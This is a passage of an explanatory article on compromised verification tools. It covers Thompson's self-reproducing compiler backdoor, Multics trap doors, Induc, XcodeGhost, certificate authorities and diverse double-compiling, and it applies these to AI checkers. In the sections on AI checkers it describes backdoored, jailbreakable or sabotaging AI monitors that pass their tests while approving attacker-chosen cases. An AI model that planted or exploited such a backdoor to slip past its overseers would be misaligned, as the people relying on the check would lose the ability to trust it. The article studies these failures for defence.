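# Compromised verification tools: compiler backdoors, certificate authority breaches and AI checkers

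## Compilers, certificates and AI checkers: the basic terms

A verification tool is a program or organisation that checks something for people who cannot check it themselves. Virus scanners check files, and certificate authorities check the identity of websites. Companies have recently begun using AI systems to check other AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Most people leave most of this work to other people or to tools, because doing it themselves would mean, for example, reading all the code on their own laptops.

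Anyone who relies on a checker is exposed to its faults, and is usually no better able to inspect the checker than to inspect the thing it checks.

### Source code, executables and compilers

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language such as C or Go that a trained person can read. A program called a compiler translates the source code into an executable (also called a binary), a file of numeric machine instructions that the computer runs. Reading an executable directly is slow, specialised work, so reviewers who judge a program clean have nearly always read its source code and trusted the compiler to translate it correctly. Even with open-source systems such as Linux, where anyone may read the code, almost nobody checks that the distributed executables match it, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), an essay on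 the classic compiler attack.

A compiler is itself a program, so it needs a compiler too. Most widely used compilers are self-hosting, which means they are written in the language they compile, and each version needs an earlier version to build it. This lets developers work in the language they know best, and any improvement in the compiler's output also improves the compiler. Developers must write the first compiler for a new language in an older language and switch later. Go, for example, made this switch after version 1.4, whose compiler was written in C. Go 1.4 compiles Go 1.5, Go 1.5 compiles Go 1.6, and so on to the present.

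Self-hosting allows a fact to survive in the executable after it has vanished from the source code. The essay gives a harmless example. In C, a backslash followed by the letter n stands for a line break, which the computer stores as the number 10. The compiler has to make that conversion. Suppose its source code amounts to "on meeting backslash-n, produce backslash-n". That is circular, and a compiler without the rule already in it cannot process the line. So the programmer first writes the number 10, builds the compiler and installs it. She then replaces the 10 with backslash-n, and the source code compiles because the installed executable already contains the number. From then on the 10 appears nowhere in the source code, and each compiler executable passes it on to the next one.

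Nobody was hiding anything there, but someone could use the same route to hide a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a program (or, in later cases, an AI model) that serves whoever planted it. A compiler backdoor can be highly selective. According to the essay, it is fairly easy to write compiler code that recognises one particular program and alters it during translation, while translating every other program correctly. Such code would be easy to spot in the compiler's source, but Ken Thompson's self-reproducing compiler backdoor is the classic demonstration that a backdoor can persist after its code is removed from the source.

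### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash, also called a message digest, is a short fingerprint that a fixed public procedure computes from a file. Comparing hashes is a quick way to check whether two executables are the same, or whether a download arrived intact. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), a specification from the United States government's standards institute, describes several such procedures. One of them, SHA-256, takes a file of any length below 2⁶⁴ bits and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Any change to the file will, with very high probability, change the hash. The standard calls these procedures secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two different files with the same hash.

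A user can therefore compare two files of any size by comparing their 64-character hashes. A match shows that the files are identical but not that they are safe, since a malicious file also has a hash. Publishing the hash beside the download helps little if an intruder can edit the page, because he can replace both the file and the hash.

A digital signature guards against that intruder by tying the hash to a key he does not have. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a signatory holds two mathematically related keys, one private and one public. She hashes the file, feeds the hash and her private key into the signing procedure, and sends the resulting signature with the file. The recipient hashes the file again and uses the signatory's public key to check the signature against the new hash. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed the file and nobody has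 changed it since.

A signature identifies only the "holder of the private key", who may not be the key's owner. NIST warns that the security of the whole system depends on keeping that key secret. A thief who copies it can produce signatures that no recipient can tell from the owner's. Even when the key is safe, a signature is evidence of a file's origin, not its quality. A company can sign a harmful executable in good faith if somebody tampered with the file before it was signed.

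### Certificates, and what a browser does with them

To check a digital signature, the recipient needs the signer's public key, and somebody has to establish whose key it is. Two friends could read their keys to each other over the telephone, but that would not work for a browser, which connects to thousands of websites run by strangers.

The web's solution is the certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given website. An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) signs it. Browsers and operating systems each have a root store, the list of authorities whose certificates they accept. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) about Chrome's root store describes much of what happens when someone opens a secure page, such as a bank's.

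The bank's server sends its certificate. The browser checks that the name on it matches the address the customer asked for, and that its signature traces back, often through an intermediate certificate, to an authority in the root store. It also checks that the certificate is within its validity dates, that the keys and algorithms are of acceptable quality, and that no authority in the chain is on a blocklist. The server must then prove that it holds the private key matching the certificate's public key, and the two sides set up an encrypted connection. This takes a fraction of a second, and the customer sees nothing unless a check fails and the browser shows a warning page.

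The chain of signatures ends at an authority's root certificate, which is self-signed, meaning that the authority vouches for its own key. That signature proves nothing to a stranger. The root certificate carries weight because the browser maker has decided to include it. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) commits the company to choosing authorities on publicly available and verified information and to reviewing them continually, and it reserves the right to remove those that break the rules. The bank's customer therefore relies on an authority she has probably never heard of and on the browser maker's judgement of that authority.

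She relies on all the other authorities as well. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wrote after the DigiNotar breach of 2011, explains that browsers accept a certificate for any website from any authority on the list. An attacker who gains control of one authority can therefore impersonate sites that never did business with it. ENISA counted about 600 authorities in browsers' lists at the time and concluded that the system was as secure as the weakest of them. Users with special reason to worry, such as political activists, could not switch to a safer authority. Google has since added further conditions in Chrome, including one that relies on public logs of certificates, but users still depend on a list that other people maintain.

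### AI checkers

An AI checker is an AI system that tests, grades, monitors or audits another AI system, often an AI agent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses an international standard's definition of an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. The paper treats being "agentic" as a matter of degree, which seems right. Software that scores an application for a human to decide on is barely agentic. The paper's example of a strongly agentic system reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions with no human approval between steps.

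Checkers can be used at different stages. *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Buyers mostly encounter checkers that do monitoring. *When AI agents slip the leash*, in The Indian Express, describes monitoring as watching what an agent does while it acts, rather than looking only at the finished result.

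The owner of a small wholesale firm might use an AI agent from one supplier to handle and pay her invoices. She cannot inspect the agent, because its core is a model, a very large file of numbers produced by training, and no source code spells out what the agent will do with a given invoice. She could read its activity log, but the agent works faster than she reads, and the agent or its supplier might be able to alter the log. She might therefore use a second AI to watch the first. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is building a product of this kind, called Watcher, for coding agents. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Watcher checks the actions of agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex before they are carried out. A fast general filter passes anything suspicious to a more specialised check, which can block the action or ask a human to confirm it.

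It matters whether the owner buys her checker from another company or accepts one that the agent's supplier offers with the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that she establish who controls the checker, what components it shares with the agent, and who could have altered the records it works from. They grade each of these from 0 to 3 and use the lowest grade for the whole audit. A checker from the agent's supplier grades poorly on control. One from a different company grades better, but it may still run on the same underlying model as the agent, because many companies build their products on models from a handful of developers.

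Whichever she picks, the owner now has two AI systems that she cannot inspect.

### Mistaken checkers and compromised checkers

AI checkers make some unusual mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, warns that an AI judge may give identical outputs different scores on different runs, and that a model grading its own output will be lenient. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that current monitors tend to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to trigger an alarm, and agents that use a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. He also observed that a monitor can be no better than the boundary it checks against, and many organisations never write down what their agents may do.

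These are the faults of a checker that is merely mistaken, meaning that nobody chose which cases it gets wrong. Its past record is therefore a fair guide to how often it will err in future, provided the test cases resemble the real ones, and a buyer can sensibly compare two such checkers by counting their errors.

A compromised checker fails on cases that an attacker chose, so its track record is close to worthless as evidence of reliability. Suppose, using invented figures, that the wholesaler tests two checkers on 500 past invoices, each containing a problem. One checker is uncompromised and misses 2% of problems, so she will see about ten misses. The other is flawless except that it approves any invoice naming a certain bank account, which appears in one ordinary invoice in a million. The chance that the account appears anywhere in her 500 invoices is about one in 2,000. She will almost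 certainly see a score of about 98% for the uncompromised checker and 100% for the compromised one, and buy the compromised one. The account's rarity in ordinary invoices doesn't protect her afterwards, because whoever planted the backdoor decides when an invoice naming that account arrives.

With both compilers and certificates, a single bad output among many good ones can do harm. A compiler that mistranslates only one program will pass any test that leaves that program out, and an attacker needs only one false certificate to impersonate a website.

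Older, more mechanical checks can be corrupted just as AI judges can. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends compilers and test suites wherever they apply, as "the gold standard", because they return an objective pass or fail that no eloquent argument can change. That is good advice for guarding against mistakes and persuasion, but a repeatable check can still be corrupt, as when a backdoored compiler gives the same wrong output every time.

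The line between a mistaken checker and a compromised one is not always sharp. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how inspectors might police an agreement to limit some kinds of AI research, proposes AI systems that screen the code of high-risk organisations. These reviewers would need to have the relevant skills, not be "jailbreakable" (open to manipulation through crafted inputs), and not be trying to sabotage the verification. A reviewer that lacks skill is mistaken, and one that sabotages is compromised, even if the tendency arose in training without anyone planting it. A jailbreakable reviewer falls somewhere between. Nobody built the weakness in, but an adversary who finds it can choose which cases the reviewer gets wrong, and while he exploits it the user is no better off than with a backdoor. However, an honest supplier that learns of a weakness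 has every reason to fix it, whereas the supplier of a compromised checker may be the very party the user needs protection from.

*Frontier AI Auditing* reserves the term "treaty-grade verification" for audits whose conclusions hold up even if the audited party takes every opportunity to cut corners and deceive. A compromised checker gives us reason to suspect the auditor of deception too, and then whoever audits the auditor. A person with a business to run cannot keep checking each of them for long. She needs to know how she, or others acting for her, can expose a compromised checker or put it out of use before it does much harm, without trusting another checker that she is equally unable to inspect.

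## Ken Thompson's self-reproducing compiler backdoor

The idea of a backdoor that stays in a compiler's executable after it has been removed from the source code goes back to a United States Air Force study of the early 1970s. The Air Force wanted better security in Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer. The manufacturer, Honeywell, replied that Multics was already secure enough, so two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, set out to show that it was not. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) described several kinds of "trap door", their term for a backdoor.

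An intruder could add a trap door to the operating system's executable, where nobody reading the source code would see it, but recompiling the system would remove it. Karger and Schell saw that an intruder could get round this by altering the compiler instead. Most of the core of Multics was in the language PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An altered compiler could insert a trap door into each core module it translated and leave the extra code out of the listing it printed for programmers. It could do the same when compiling its own source code, so that the trap door would survive "even when the compiler is recompiled".

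The two officers thought this attack would be harder than the others they described, since the intruder would need to know the compiler's design in detail. They still considered it practical, at perhaps five times the cost of the others, which comes to less than $20,000. They pointed out that even several hundred times the costs they listed would be a small sum for a foreign agent.

This undercut one of their own recommendations. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that their report advised customers to recompile the system from source code, and that the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the source code for that purpose. If the compiler were corrupted, recompiling would infect the system. They never built such a compiler, but they planted a simpler, disarmed trap door in the development copy of Multics at MIT and confirmed that Honeywell shipped it to the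 Pentagon. Although their report contained a hint, nobody found the trap door until roughly a year after the report came out, when an audit at General Motors turned up an error code that made no sense.

### Thompson's three stages

Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs, read about the compiler trap door and built one. He described it in October 1983 in his lecture for the Turing Award, one of the main prizes in computing. In the three-page printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), he credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" because he could no longer find the report. Karger and Schell later sent him a copy. Thompson's explanation has three stages, and the attack combines the first two.

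Thompson begins with a program that prints its own source code. A backdoor that is to survive rebuilding has to write a complete copy of itself into each new compiler, including the part that does the copying. A program can do this by storing its text once and using it twice, which avoids an endless series of copies within copies. Schwartz (1982), in *self reproducing program*, a message to an online discussion group, gave a C program of about a hundred characters that works this way. Most of it is a template, a stored copy of the program's own text with four gaps in it. The last instruction reproduces the whole program by printing the template with the gaps filled, in order, by a quotation mark, the template itself with its gaps still open, another quotation mark, and a line break.

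Thompson used a longer self-reproducing program. He pointed out that another program could easily write it and that it could carry any amount of "excess baggage", which would be copied along with the rest. The attack copies the backdoor in the same way that his printed example copies a harmless comment.

In the next stage, a self-hosting compiler keeps a fact that its source code no longer contains, such as the number 10 for a line break. Thompson's lecture goes through the same steps for another symbol, the vertical tab, and he called the result as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. "Learning" is a generous word, since a number only passes from one executable to the next, but a programmer can pass on much more this way.

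In the final stage, Thompson creates a backdoor by adding two pieces of code to the compiler. The first detects the source code of login, the Unix program that checks passwords, and alters the translation so that login accepts a password known to Thompson as well as the user's own. If this were the only change, anyone glancing through the compiler's source code would soon find it. The second piece detects the compiler's own source code and uses the self-printing trick to insert both pieces into the translation. Thompson builds this altered compiler once, installs it, and restores the original source code.

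The trusting-trust attack is a backdoor in a compiler's executable that reinserts itself whenever someone rebuilds the compiler from clean source code. Thompson demonstrated the attack on a compiler but noted that it would also work on other programs that handle programs, such as assemblers and loaders. An AI agent that edits its own code arguably belongs on the same list.

### One compiler, built three times

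For forty years people knew the attack mainly from the lecture's sketches. In 2023 the programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original code, ran it on a simulated 1975 Unix system, and published the results with line-by-line notes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. He used a clean compiler to build the backdoored version and, for comparison, to compile the clean source code. He then compiled the clean source code with the backdoored compiler, and compiled it again with the resulting compiler.

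| Build | Source code of the compiler | Compiler that translates it | Size of the new executable | What the new executable does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Clean | Clean | 10,724 bytes | Translates every program correctly |
| First | Contains the backdoor | Clean | 12,918 bytes | Puts the backdoor into login and into any new compiler |
| Second | Clean | Product of the first build | 12,918 bytes | The same |
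| Third | Clean | Product of the second build | 12,918 bytes | The same |

The source code contains the backdoor only for the first build, so a reviewer who later reads every line of the compiler and of login will not find it. Cox installed the result as the system's compiler, rebuilt it once more from the clean source code, and again got 12,918 bytes. He then compiled login, also from clean source code, and logged in to the machine's most powerful account with Thompson's secret password.

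The backdoor makes the executable about a fifth larger, but a victim who has only the corrupted compiler can't compare its size with the clean version's 10,724 bytes. Rebuilding the compiler from its source code and comparing the result with the existing executable doesn't expose the backdoor either, because Thompson's compiler reproduces itself exactly, as a clean one does. Cox's first and second executables did differ by six bytes, but only because the compiler stores the name of the source file and he had given the altered file a different name. The second and third were identical, bit for bit.

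### How little code it took

Thompson's code came to 99 lines, plus a 20-line script that prepared the self-copying part. It worked on the text of a program as the compiler read it in. When a line exactly matched the one in which login encrypted the user's password, the code added a few instructions after it. When it found certain distinctive lines of the compiler's own source code, it added the code needed to copy the backdoor into the new compiler. The compiler had an option that showed programmers their source code after this early stage of processing. This would have revealed the additions, so Thompson made the backdoor do nothing when the option was on.

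Compilers were small programs in 1975, but the trick also works on a modern one. Cox wrote an equivalent for the Go compiler of 2023. His version, which only changed the greeting printed by a test program, was also short, and it persisted after he had removed every change from the source code and rebuilt the compiler.

The surviving code also settles whether the compiler existed. In an exchange among Unix historians that began with a message from Wilson (2000), one participant asked whether anyone had confirmed this independently, or whether the compiler was "just a parable about viral code". There are now two copies of the same files. Thompson sent one to Cox, and the other was on an old tape of Ritchie's, dated July 1975. Cox dates the code to between June 1974, when the Air Force report appeared, and June 1975.

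### Discovery at Bell Labs

Thompson did try the backdoor on other people. Cox concludes from the many versions of the story that the target was PWB, another Bell Labs group with its own Unix machines, though some retellings name a group called USG. In the mailing-list discussion *Thompson trojan put into practice*, McIlroy (2021) recalls that someone at PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research group's computer and copied it. Thompson told an audience in 2023 that he had more or less arranged the theft to see whether the thieves would find the backdoor.

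Mashey (1982), writing in *Joy of Reproduction* as a user of one of the infected systems, explains that C was changing so fast that last month's compiler often could not compile this month's compiler source. PWB therefore had to accept a ready-made executable along with the source code each time, which "helped the trap considerably".

The usual story is that the compiler's growing size gave the backdoor away. Thompson himself says in *Thompson trojan put into practice* (2021) that PWB recompiled the compiler and found it one byte larger, then recompiled it and found it larger again. "The extra byte was my bug," he adds. He had told Cox that the backdoor added a stray zero to a stored string on every rebuild. His account cannot be exact, because executables on that system always had an even number of bytes. Cox calculates that the file would have grown by two bytes on every second rebuild.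 The surviving version does not have the bug, and Thompson did not keep the one that did, so nobody can reproduce the growth from the original code.

Mashey, writing 39 years earlier, gives a different clue. Executables of the time often included a list of the names of their parts, and PWB found a name in the compiler's list that appeared nowhere in its source code. He says they would never have noticed if Thompson had not been "lazy" and made the extra code a separate, named function. Linderman (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, supports this account. He remembers that a colleague, Larry Wehr, listed the names, possibly because the growing file had made him curious, and found the stray one. If so, both stories are true and describe successive steps. The evidence for the stray name is stronger, since Mashey was among those who received the altered compiler and wrote within about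 seven years of the event. The evidence for the growth is mainly Thompson's memory, but he had no obvious reason to invent a bug in his own program.

Witnesses disagree more about the ending. Thompson says that PWB tinkered with the compiler until the self-copying part broke, and he is not sure they ever understood what they had. Mashey writes as though they did, but he doubts that anyone would have worked it out if Thompson had not left his files on the research computer. Mashey's message was prompted by one from Ritchie (1982), *Joy of reproduction*. A fuller copy of Ritchie's message survives in *Need trojan horse info*, where he says that the backdoor lasted several months, until someone copied in a clean executable of the affected part from another system. *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes written long afterwards, gives a second-hand account in which PWB rebuilt the compiler from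 assembly code, a low-level form of the program.

Ritchie also promised that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained the backdoor, though he admitted to "considerable temptation" because the National Security Agency was acquiring Unix at about that time. According to a rumour, the altered login program reached BBN, an outside research company, where somebody used it to log in as "kt". Thompson denied this to Cox. Cox adds that the secret password worked only for accounts that already existed, which is a good argument against the rumour if BBN had no account called "kt".

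### Was the disassembler rigged too?

In some versions of the story, Thompson's compiler also rigged the disassembler, a tool that turns an executable back into a readable list of machine instructions. Anyone who suspected a compiler would naturally use one. According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the victim looked at the disassembled executables and noticed nothing because of this rigging.

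The evidence for this is poor. Neither Thompson's lecture nor the accounts by Ritchie, Mashey and the others who were at Bell Labs mention a disassembler. The surviving code looks only for login and the compiler. In the exchange that followed Wilson's message of 2000, Tim Shoppa speculated that Thompson might have tampered with the tool that displays the contents of files, but he thought that patching every such tool would be far more complicated. PWB's experience also counts against the claim, because an ordinary inspection tool gave the group a correct list of the names in the compiler, including the one that exposed the backdoor.

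A lost version may still have done more, since Thompson did not keep the one with the bug. A corrupted compiler could also, in principle, alter a disassembler when it compiles one. But the attacker would have to add another pattern and another alteration for each tool he wanted to corrupt, and know in advance which tools the victim had.

### Induc and XcodeGhost

Thompson's experiment stayed inside one company. Two later infections spread through programmers' tools to the public, and their makers used simpler methods.

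Antivirus companies identified the Induc virus in August 2009. It attacked Delphi, a toolkit for writing Windows programs that was popular with small software firms. When someone ran an infected program, Induc searched the computer for one of several older versions of Delphi. If it found one, it added its code to a standard library file that Delphi includes in practically every program it builds. Everything the developer compiled after that carried the virus to customers, and any customer who also had one of those versions of Delphi became a new source of infection. The antivirus company Sophos reported receiving more than 3,000 different infected files within days. The original Induc did nothing harmful beyond spreading, which probably helped it go unnoticed.

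XcodeGhost, discovered in September 2015, was malware spread through altered copies of Xcode, Apple's toolkit for writing iPhone apps. Downloading Xcode from Apple was slow in China, so many developers there got it from local file-sharing services, where someone had posted the altered copies. These copies added a hidden component to every app a developer built, and the component sent details of the user's phone to the attacker's server. Apple reviewed the infected apps and approved them for its store, including a version of WeChat, China's main messaging app. Early counts included only a few dozen apps, but Apple's internal emails, which became public in 2021 during its court case with Epic Games, gave totals of about 2,500 apps and 128 million users.

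Only Induc reproduced itself through compilation. XcodeGhost could not spread from an infected app, because a phone does not build other apps, or from one altered copy of Xcode to another. A developer could remove it by deleting the altered copy, downloading Xcode from Apple and rebuilding her app. A Delphi developer could restore the library file, but the next infected program she ran would infect it again.

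Even so, Induc was not strictly a trusting-trust attack, because it left the compiler's executable unchanged and infected a library file beside it, where a comparison with the original file would reveal it. As with Thompson's backdoor and XcodeGhost, the developers' own source code remained clean, so reading it would not have shown them why their customers' antivirus programs were raising alerts.

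Cox says that nobody needs Thompson's backdoor, because there are far easier ways to attack people through the software they install. Induc and XcodeGhost, for example, required no knowledge of the compiler's source code. It is therefore unsurprising that there is no well-known trusting-trust attack in the wild, but this is weak evidence that there has never been one, because a careful attack would be very hard to notice.

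### Thompson's moral

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this rule covers more than a program's source code. If a programmer at PWB had distrusted the login program and written a new one herself, but kept the one line on which the backdoor depended, Thompson could still have logged in. So "totally" has to include the compiler. It must also include the assembler, the loader and the hardware, since Thompson notes that backdoors become harder to detect at lower levels and that one in the processor's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to find.

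Thompson's rule is that you can't trust code you didn't create entirely yourself. Nobody, including Thompson, has created everything their software depends on, so the rule rules out all software equally and can't help a business owner choose between two suppliers. It also overrates one's own work, because someone who built everything herself would avoid other people's backdoors but could still make mistakes.

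Thompson also makes a narrower claim, that no amount of checking source code will protect a user from untrusted code. The demonstration proves this, because the same clean source code produced a clean executable in one of Cox's builds and a backdoored one in two others. A reader therefore cannot tell from the source code alone which executable she has. This is a serious problem for open-source software, whose supporters often cite the published source code as a reason for confidence. Reading the source code is still useful, because many backdoors are in it and a reviewer can find those.

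Some checks can still work, since PWB found the backdoor by comparing the executable with the source code. They were lucky that Thompson had left a bug and a named function for them to find, and a more careful attacker would have left neither. But even a careful attacker would have trouble keeping the backdoor working, because the code looks for exact lines of text. If the maintainers of login had reworded the line that encrypts the password, the next login program would have been compiled without the backdoor. An attacker who wants his backdoor to last must guess how other people will edit their programs, or keep updating it. He could write code that tolerates more changes, but the backdoor would then be larger and easier to find.

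The subtitle of Thompson's lecture suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. Thompson admits that this is sensible advice about people like him, who could plant a backdoor deliberately. It does less to protect customers when an honest developer sells them a virus without knowing it, as a Delphi developer did. To rely on people in this way, a user would have to trust everyone who had ever handled the compiler or any of its ancestors, and she has no way to find out who they were.

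David A. Wheeler's diagnosis, in his *Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, seems better. He says that everybody depends on strangers for food and shelter, and that complaining about it is a waste of time. He argues that the trouble with compilers was that people had no practical way to verify independently that an executable corresponded to its source code. Thompson's victims could rebuild their compiler as often as they liked, but only with the compiler they needed to check. According to Ritchie, the backdoor was finally removed using an executable from a different machine, which Thompson's compiler had never touched. Wheeler's test deliberately relies on that kind of independence by using a second compiler to check the first.

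## Diverse double-compiling: testing a compiler with a second compiler

Diverse double-compiling tests a compiler for a trusting-trust attack. The tester rebuilds the compiler from its source code, starting with a second, unrelated compiler, and compares the result bit for bit with the existing executable. The programmer Henry Spencer suggested the method in a very short online post in 1998. Wheeler (2005) named it and first described it in detail in a conference paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. According to Wheeler, Spencer had never pursued the idea and eventually forgot it. Most specialists had considered the attack unstoppable until the paper appeared. Bruce Schneier wrote that "everyone knows that there's no defense" when he recommended the paper in Schneier on Security.

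Wheeler (2009) recalls on his blog that some skeptical readers asked whether the test would really counter the attack, whether it would work on the large compilers people use, and whether it could handle a compiler built by a different compiler. He addressed these questions in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), which contains a formal proof and a test on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

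### The two compilations

Every compiler executable has a parent, the compiler that built it, and the test has to take the parent into account. The dissertation uses these symbols:

- cA is the executable of the compiler under test.
- sA is the source code that supposedly produced cA.
- cP is the parent, the compiler that supposedly translated sA into cA.
- sP is the parent's source code, often just an older version of sA.
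- cT is the second compiler, which Wheeler calls the "trusted" compiler.

The expression c(s, x) stands for the executable that results when compiler x translates source code s. The supplier's claim about the compiler is therefore that cA = c(sA, cP). The tester carries out two compilations of her own:

stage1 = c(sP, cT)

stage2 = c(sA, stage1) = c(sA, c(sP, cT))

In the first compilation, the tester uses the second compiler to translate the parent compiler's source code, which produces her own copy of the parent. In the second compilation, she uses that copy to translate sA, the source code of the compiler under test, which produces stage2. She then compares stage2 with cA, the existing executable of the compiler under test. If the two are identical bit for bit, then on certain assumptions cA corresponds to sA. She never runs cA or the original parent, cP, during the two compilations, so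 a backdoor in either cannot affect them.

Many compilers serve as their own parent compiler. Developers often compile a new version twice, using the first result to do the second compilation, so that the executable they release benefits from its own improvements. When a compiler is its own parent, sP and sA are the same, and the formula becomes c(sA, c(sA, cT)). The 2005 paper covered only this case and wrote A and T for cA and cT. The general version also covers compilers that depend on each other, such as a C compiler written in Java and a Java compiler written in C.

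Wheeler recommends that the tester first repeat the supplier's own process and check whether it produces cA again. An infected compiler can pass this check, as Thompson's did, so passing is no evidence that the compiler is clean. Failing usually means that the tester lacks some file or setting that the supplier used, in which case the main comparison would fail too.

### Why different compilers should lead to the same file

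Diverse double-compiling compares the outputs of two programs built from the same source code, one by cT and the other by a different compiler. It does not compare the output of cT with the output of cP, so the test can work even though two C compilers will almost never produce the same executable from the same source code. People often take that difference between compilers as a fatal objection to the method, and Wheeler complains that he has answered it repeatedly and people still don't understand.

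His example is a short C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into different executables, but both executables will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another executable. The original parent cP and the tester's stage1 are both translations of sP. They will differ as files, and one may be much slower than the other or run on a different kind of processor. But sP determines which machine instructions they both produce for any given piece of source code, so when each of them translates sA, the two resulting files should be identical.

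This is also why the tester has to compile twice. The first compilation produces stage1, whose machine code depends on how cT generates code, so she can't usefully compare it with anything. The second compilation removes that dependence, because stage1 generates code according to sP, however cT built it.

The argument works only where the programming language defines what the program must do. Wheeler gives the example of a program that reads a number and adds one. If the user types 5, every correct C compiler must produce an executable that prints 6. If the user types 2,147,483,648, executables from different compilers may print different results, because C guarantees only a much smaller range for ordinary whole numbers. A compiler whose source code relied on such a case might fail the test even though nobody had tampered with it.

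### A clean compiler, an infected one and a corrupted test

Suppose PWB, Thompson's target at Bell Labs, had owned an unrelated C compiler that could compile the same source code. For simplicity, the compiler being tested is its own parent, and its source code is clean throughout. The sizes in the table come from Cox's reconstruction.

| Compiler under test (cA) | Second compiler (cT) | stage1 | stage2 | Comparison of stage2 with cA |
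|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 10,724 bytes | Clean | Clean, size depends on cT | Clean, 10,724 bytes | Identical |
| Infected, 12,918 bytes | Clean | Clean, size depends on cT | Clean, 10,724 bytes | Different |
| Infected, 12,918 bytes | Carries the same backdoor | Infected, size depends on cT | Infected, 12,918 bytes | Identical |

With a clean compiler, both routes lead to the same file, as in the 2 + 2 example.

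If the compiler is infected, the backdoor's self-copying code is in cA, which the tester never runs. The second compiler translates the clean source code without adding anything, and so does stage1. The tester therefore gets the executable that PWB should have had, which is 2,194 bytes smaller than the infected one. She can then examine the differences between the two files, which is far easier than searching a whole executable for suspicious code.

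The test misses a backdoor if the second compiler carries the same one. The second compiler recognises the source code of the compiler under test and inserts the backdoor into stage1, which then inserts it into stage2. Stage2 exactly matches the compiler under test, so the tester wrongly concludes that the compiler is clean.

For the test to miss them, the two backdoors must have exactly the same effects. If cT plants a different backdoor, or a slightly different version of the same one, stage2 will not match cA and the tester will know something is wrong. She won't know which compiler is at fault, though, and may well suspect cA even if it is clean. A backdoor in cT that affects only login would not change the result, because the test doesn't compile login. By "trusted", Wheeler means only that the tester has good reason to believe nothing in cT will affect this test. cT may otherwise be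 full of bugs, or even malicious.

### The proof and its assumptions

Wheeler used prover9, a program that searches for logical proofs, to prove that the method works, and then ran a separate program to check every step. In his earlier proofs by hand, he had overlooked that the compilations might take place on different machines.

The main proof is short. If cT translates sP correctly, stage1 does exactly what sP specifies. If sP also specifies a compiler that translates sA correctly, stage1 translates sA correctly, and stage2 does exactly what sA specifies. So if cA is identical to stage2, cA also does exactly what sA specifies.

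The test would be of little use if clean compilers also failed it, so another proof shows that a clean compiler always passes, given some further assumptions. The supplier must really have produced cA by compiling sA with cP, and cP must do what sP specifies. Compilation must also be deterministic, meaning that the same source code always gives the same output. If stage2 and cA differ, at least one of the assumptions is false, but the proof doesn't show which one.

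Diverse double-compiling also assumes determinism, but only of the parent compiler and only when it translates sA. Some compilers write the time into the files they produce or choose at random between equally good instructions, which causes a mismatch even when nobody has tampered with the compiler. Developers can usually remove such variation, for example by fixing the starting value of a random number generator. Nondeterminism causes false alarms, but it cannot let an infected compiler pass, because the main proof does not rely on determinism.

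The tester also needs the right source code. If the supplier sends her a slightly later version, or she uses different settings or libraries, the files will differ. An infected compiler also fails the test, because no honest compilation of sA would have produced it. A mismatch can therefore result from a mistake or an attack.

A backdoor in the parent's source code can cause a more dangerous failure. Suppose an attacker adds a backdoor to the source code of version 2 of a compiler, then removes it from the source code of version 3, which the developers build with version 2. The executable of version 3 is infected although its source code is clean. A tester who correctly gives version 2 as the parent will get a match, because the source code she compiles first contains the backdoor. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack. To find the backdoor, somebody has to read the parent's source code (sP)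 as well as that of the compiler under test (sA). Someone who reads only the first and last versions of a compiler will miss it. Wheeler recommends testing every release before anyone uses it to build the next.

An infected compiler also passes the test if the second compiler has the relevant backdoor, as in the last row of the table. An ordinary bug in cT that affects the test will cause a mismatch more often than a false pass.

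The same danger applies to the machine that runs the test and the program that compares the files. A corrupted operating system could give the comparison program a clean file while running an infected one. The tester can guard against this by shutting down the suspect machine and reading its disk from another. She can also treat the operating system as part of the compiler under test, if she has its source code. Chips are harder to include because she would need to establish that two chips are the same, perhaps with an electron microscope. Contracts also often forbid even a chip's designers to see the exact layout the factory uses.

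### The demonstrations on tcc, Lisp and GCC

The first compiler Wheeler tested was tcc, a small C compiler by Fabrice Bellard, with GCC as the second compiler. The files did not match, and after much work he found two causes, both ordinary bugs.

One problem involved small numbers. The processor's instructions can store a number between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four, and tcc was meant to use the short form where possible. A bug made tcc mistranslate the part of its own source code that checked whether a number would fit. The check worked when GCC had built tcc, but a tcc that had built itself sometimes used the long form unnecessarily. Both forms do the same thing when the program runs, so users were unlikely to notice. Wheeler tracked the bug down himself before discovering that it was already on tcc's list of known defects.

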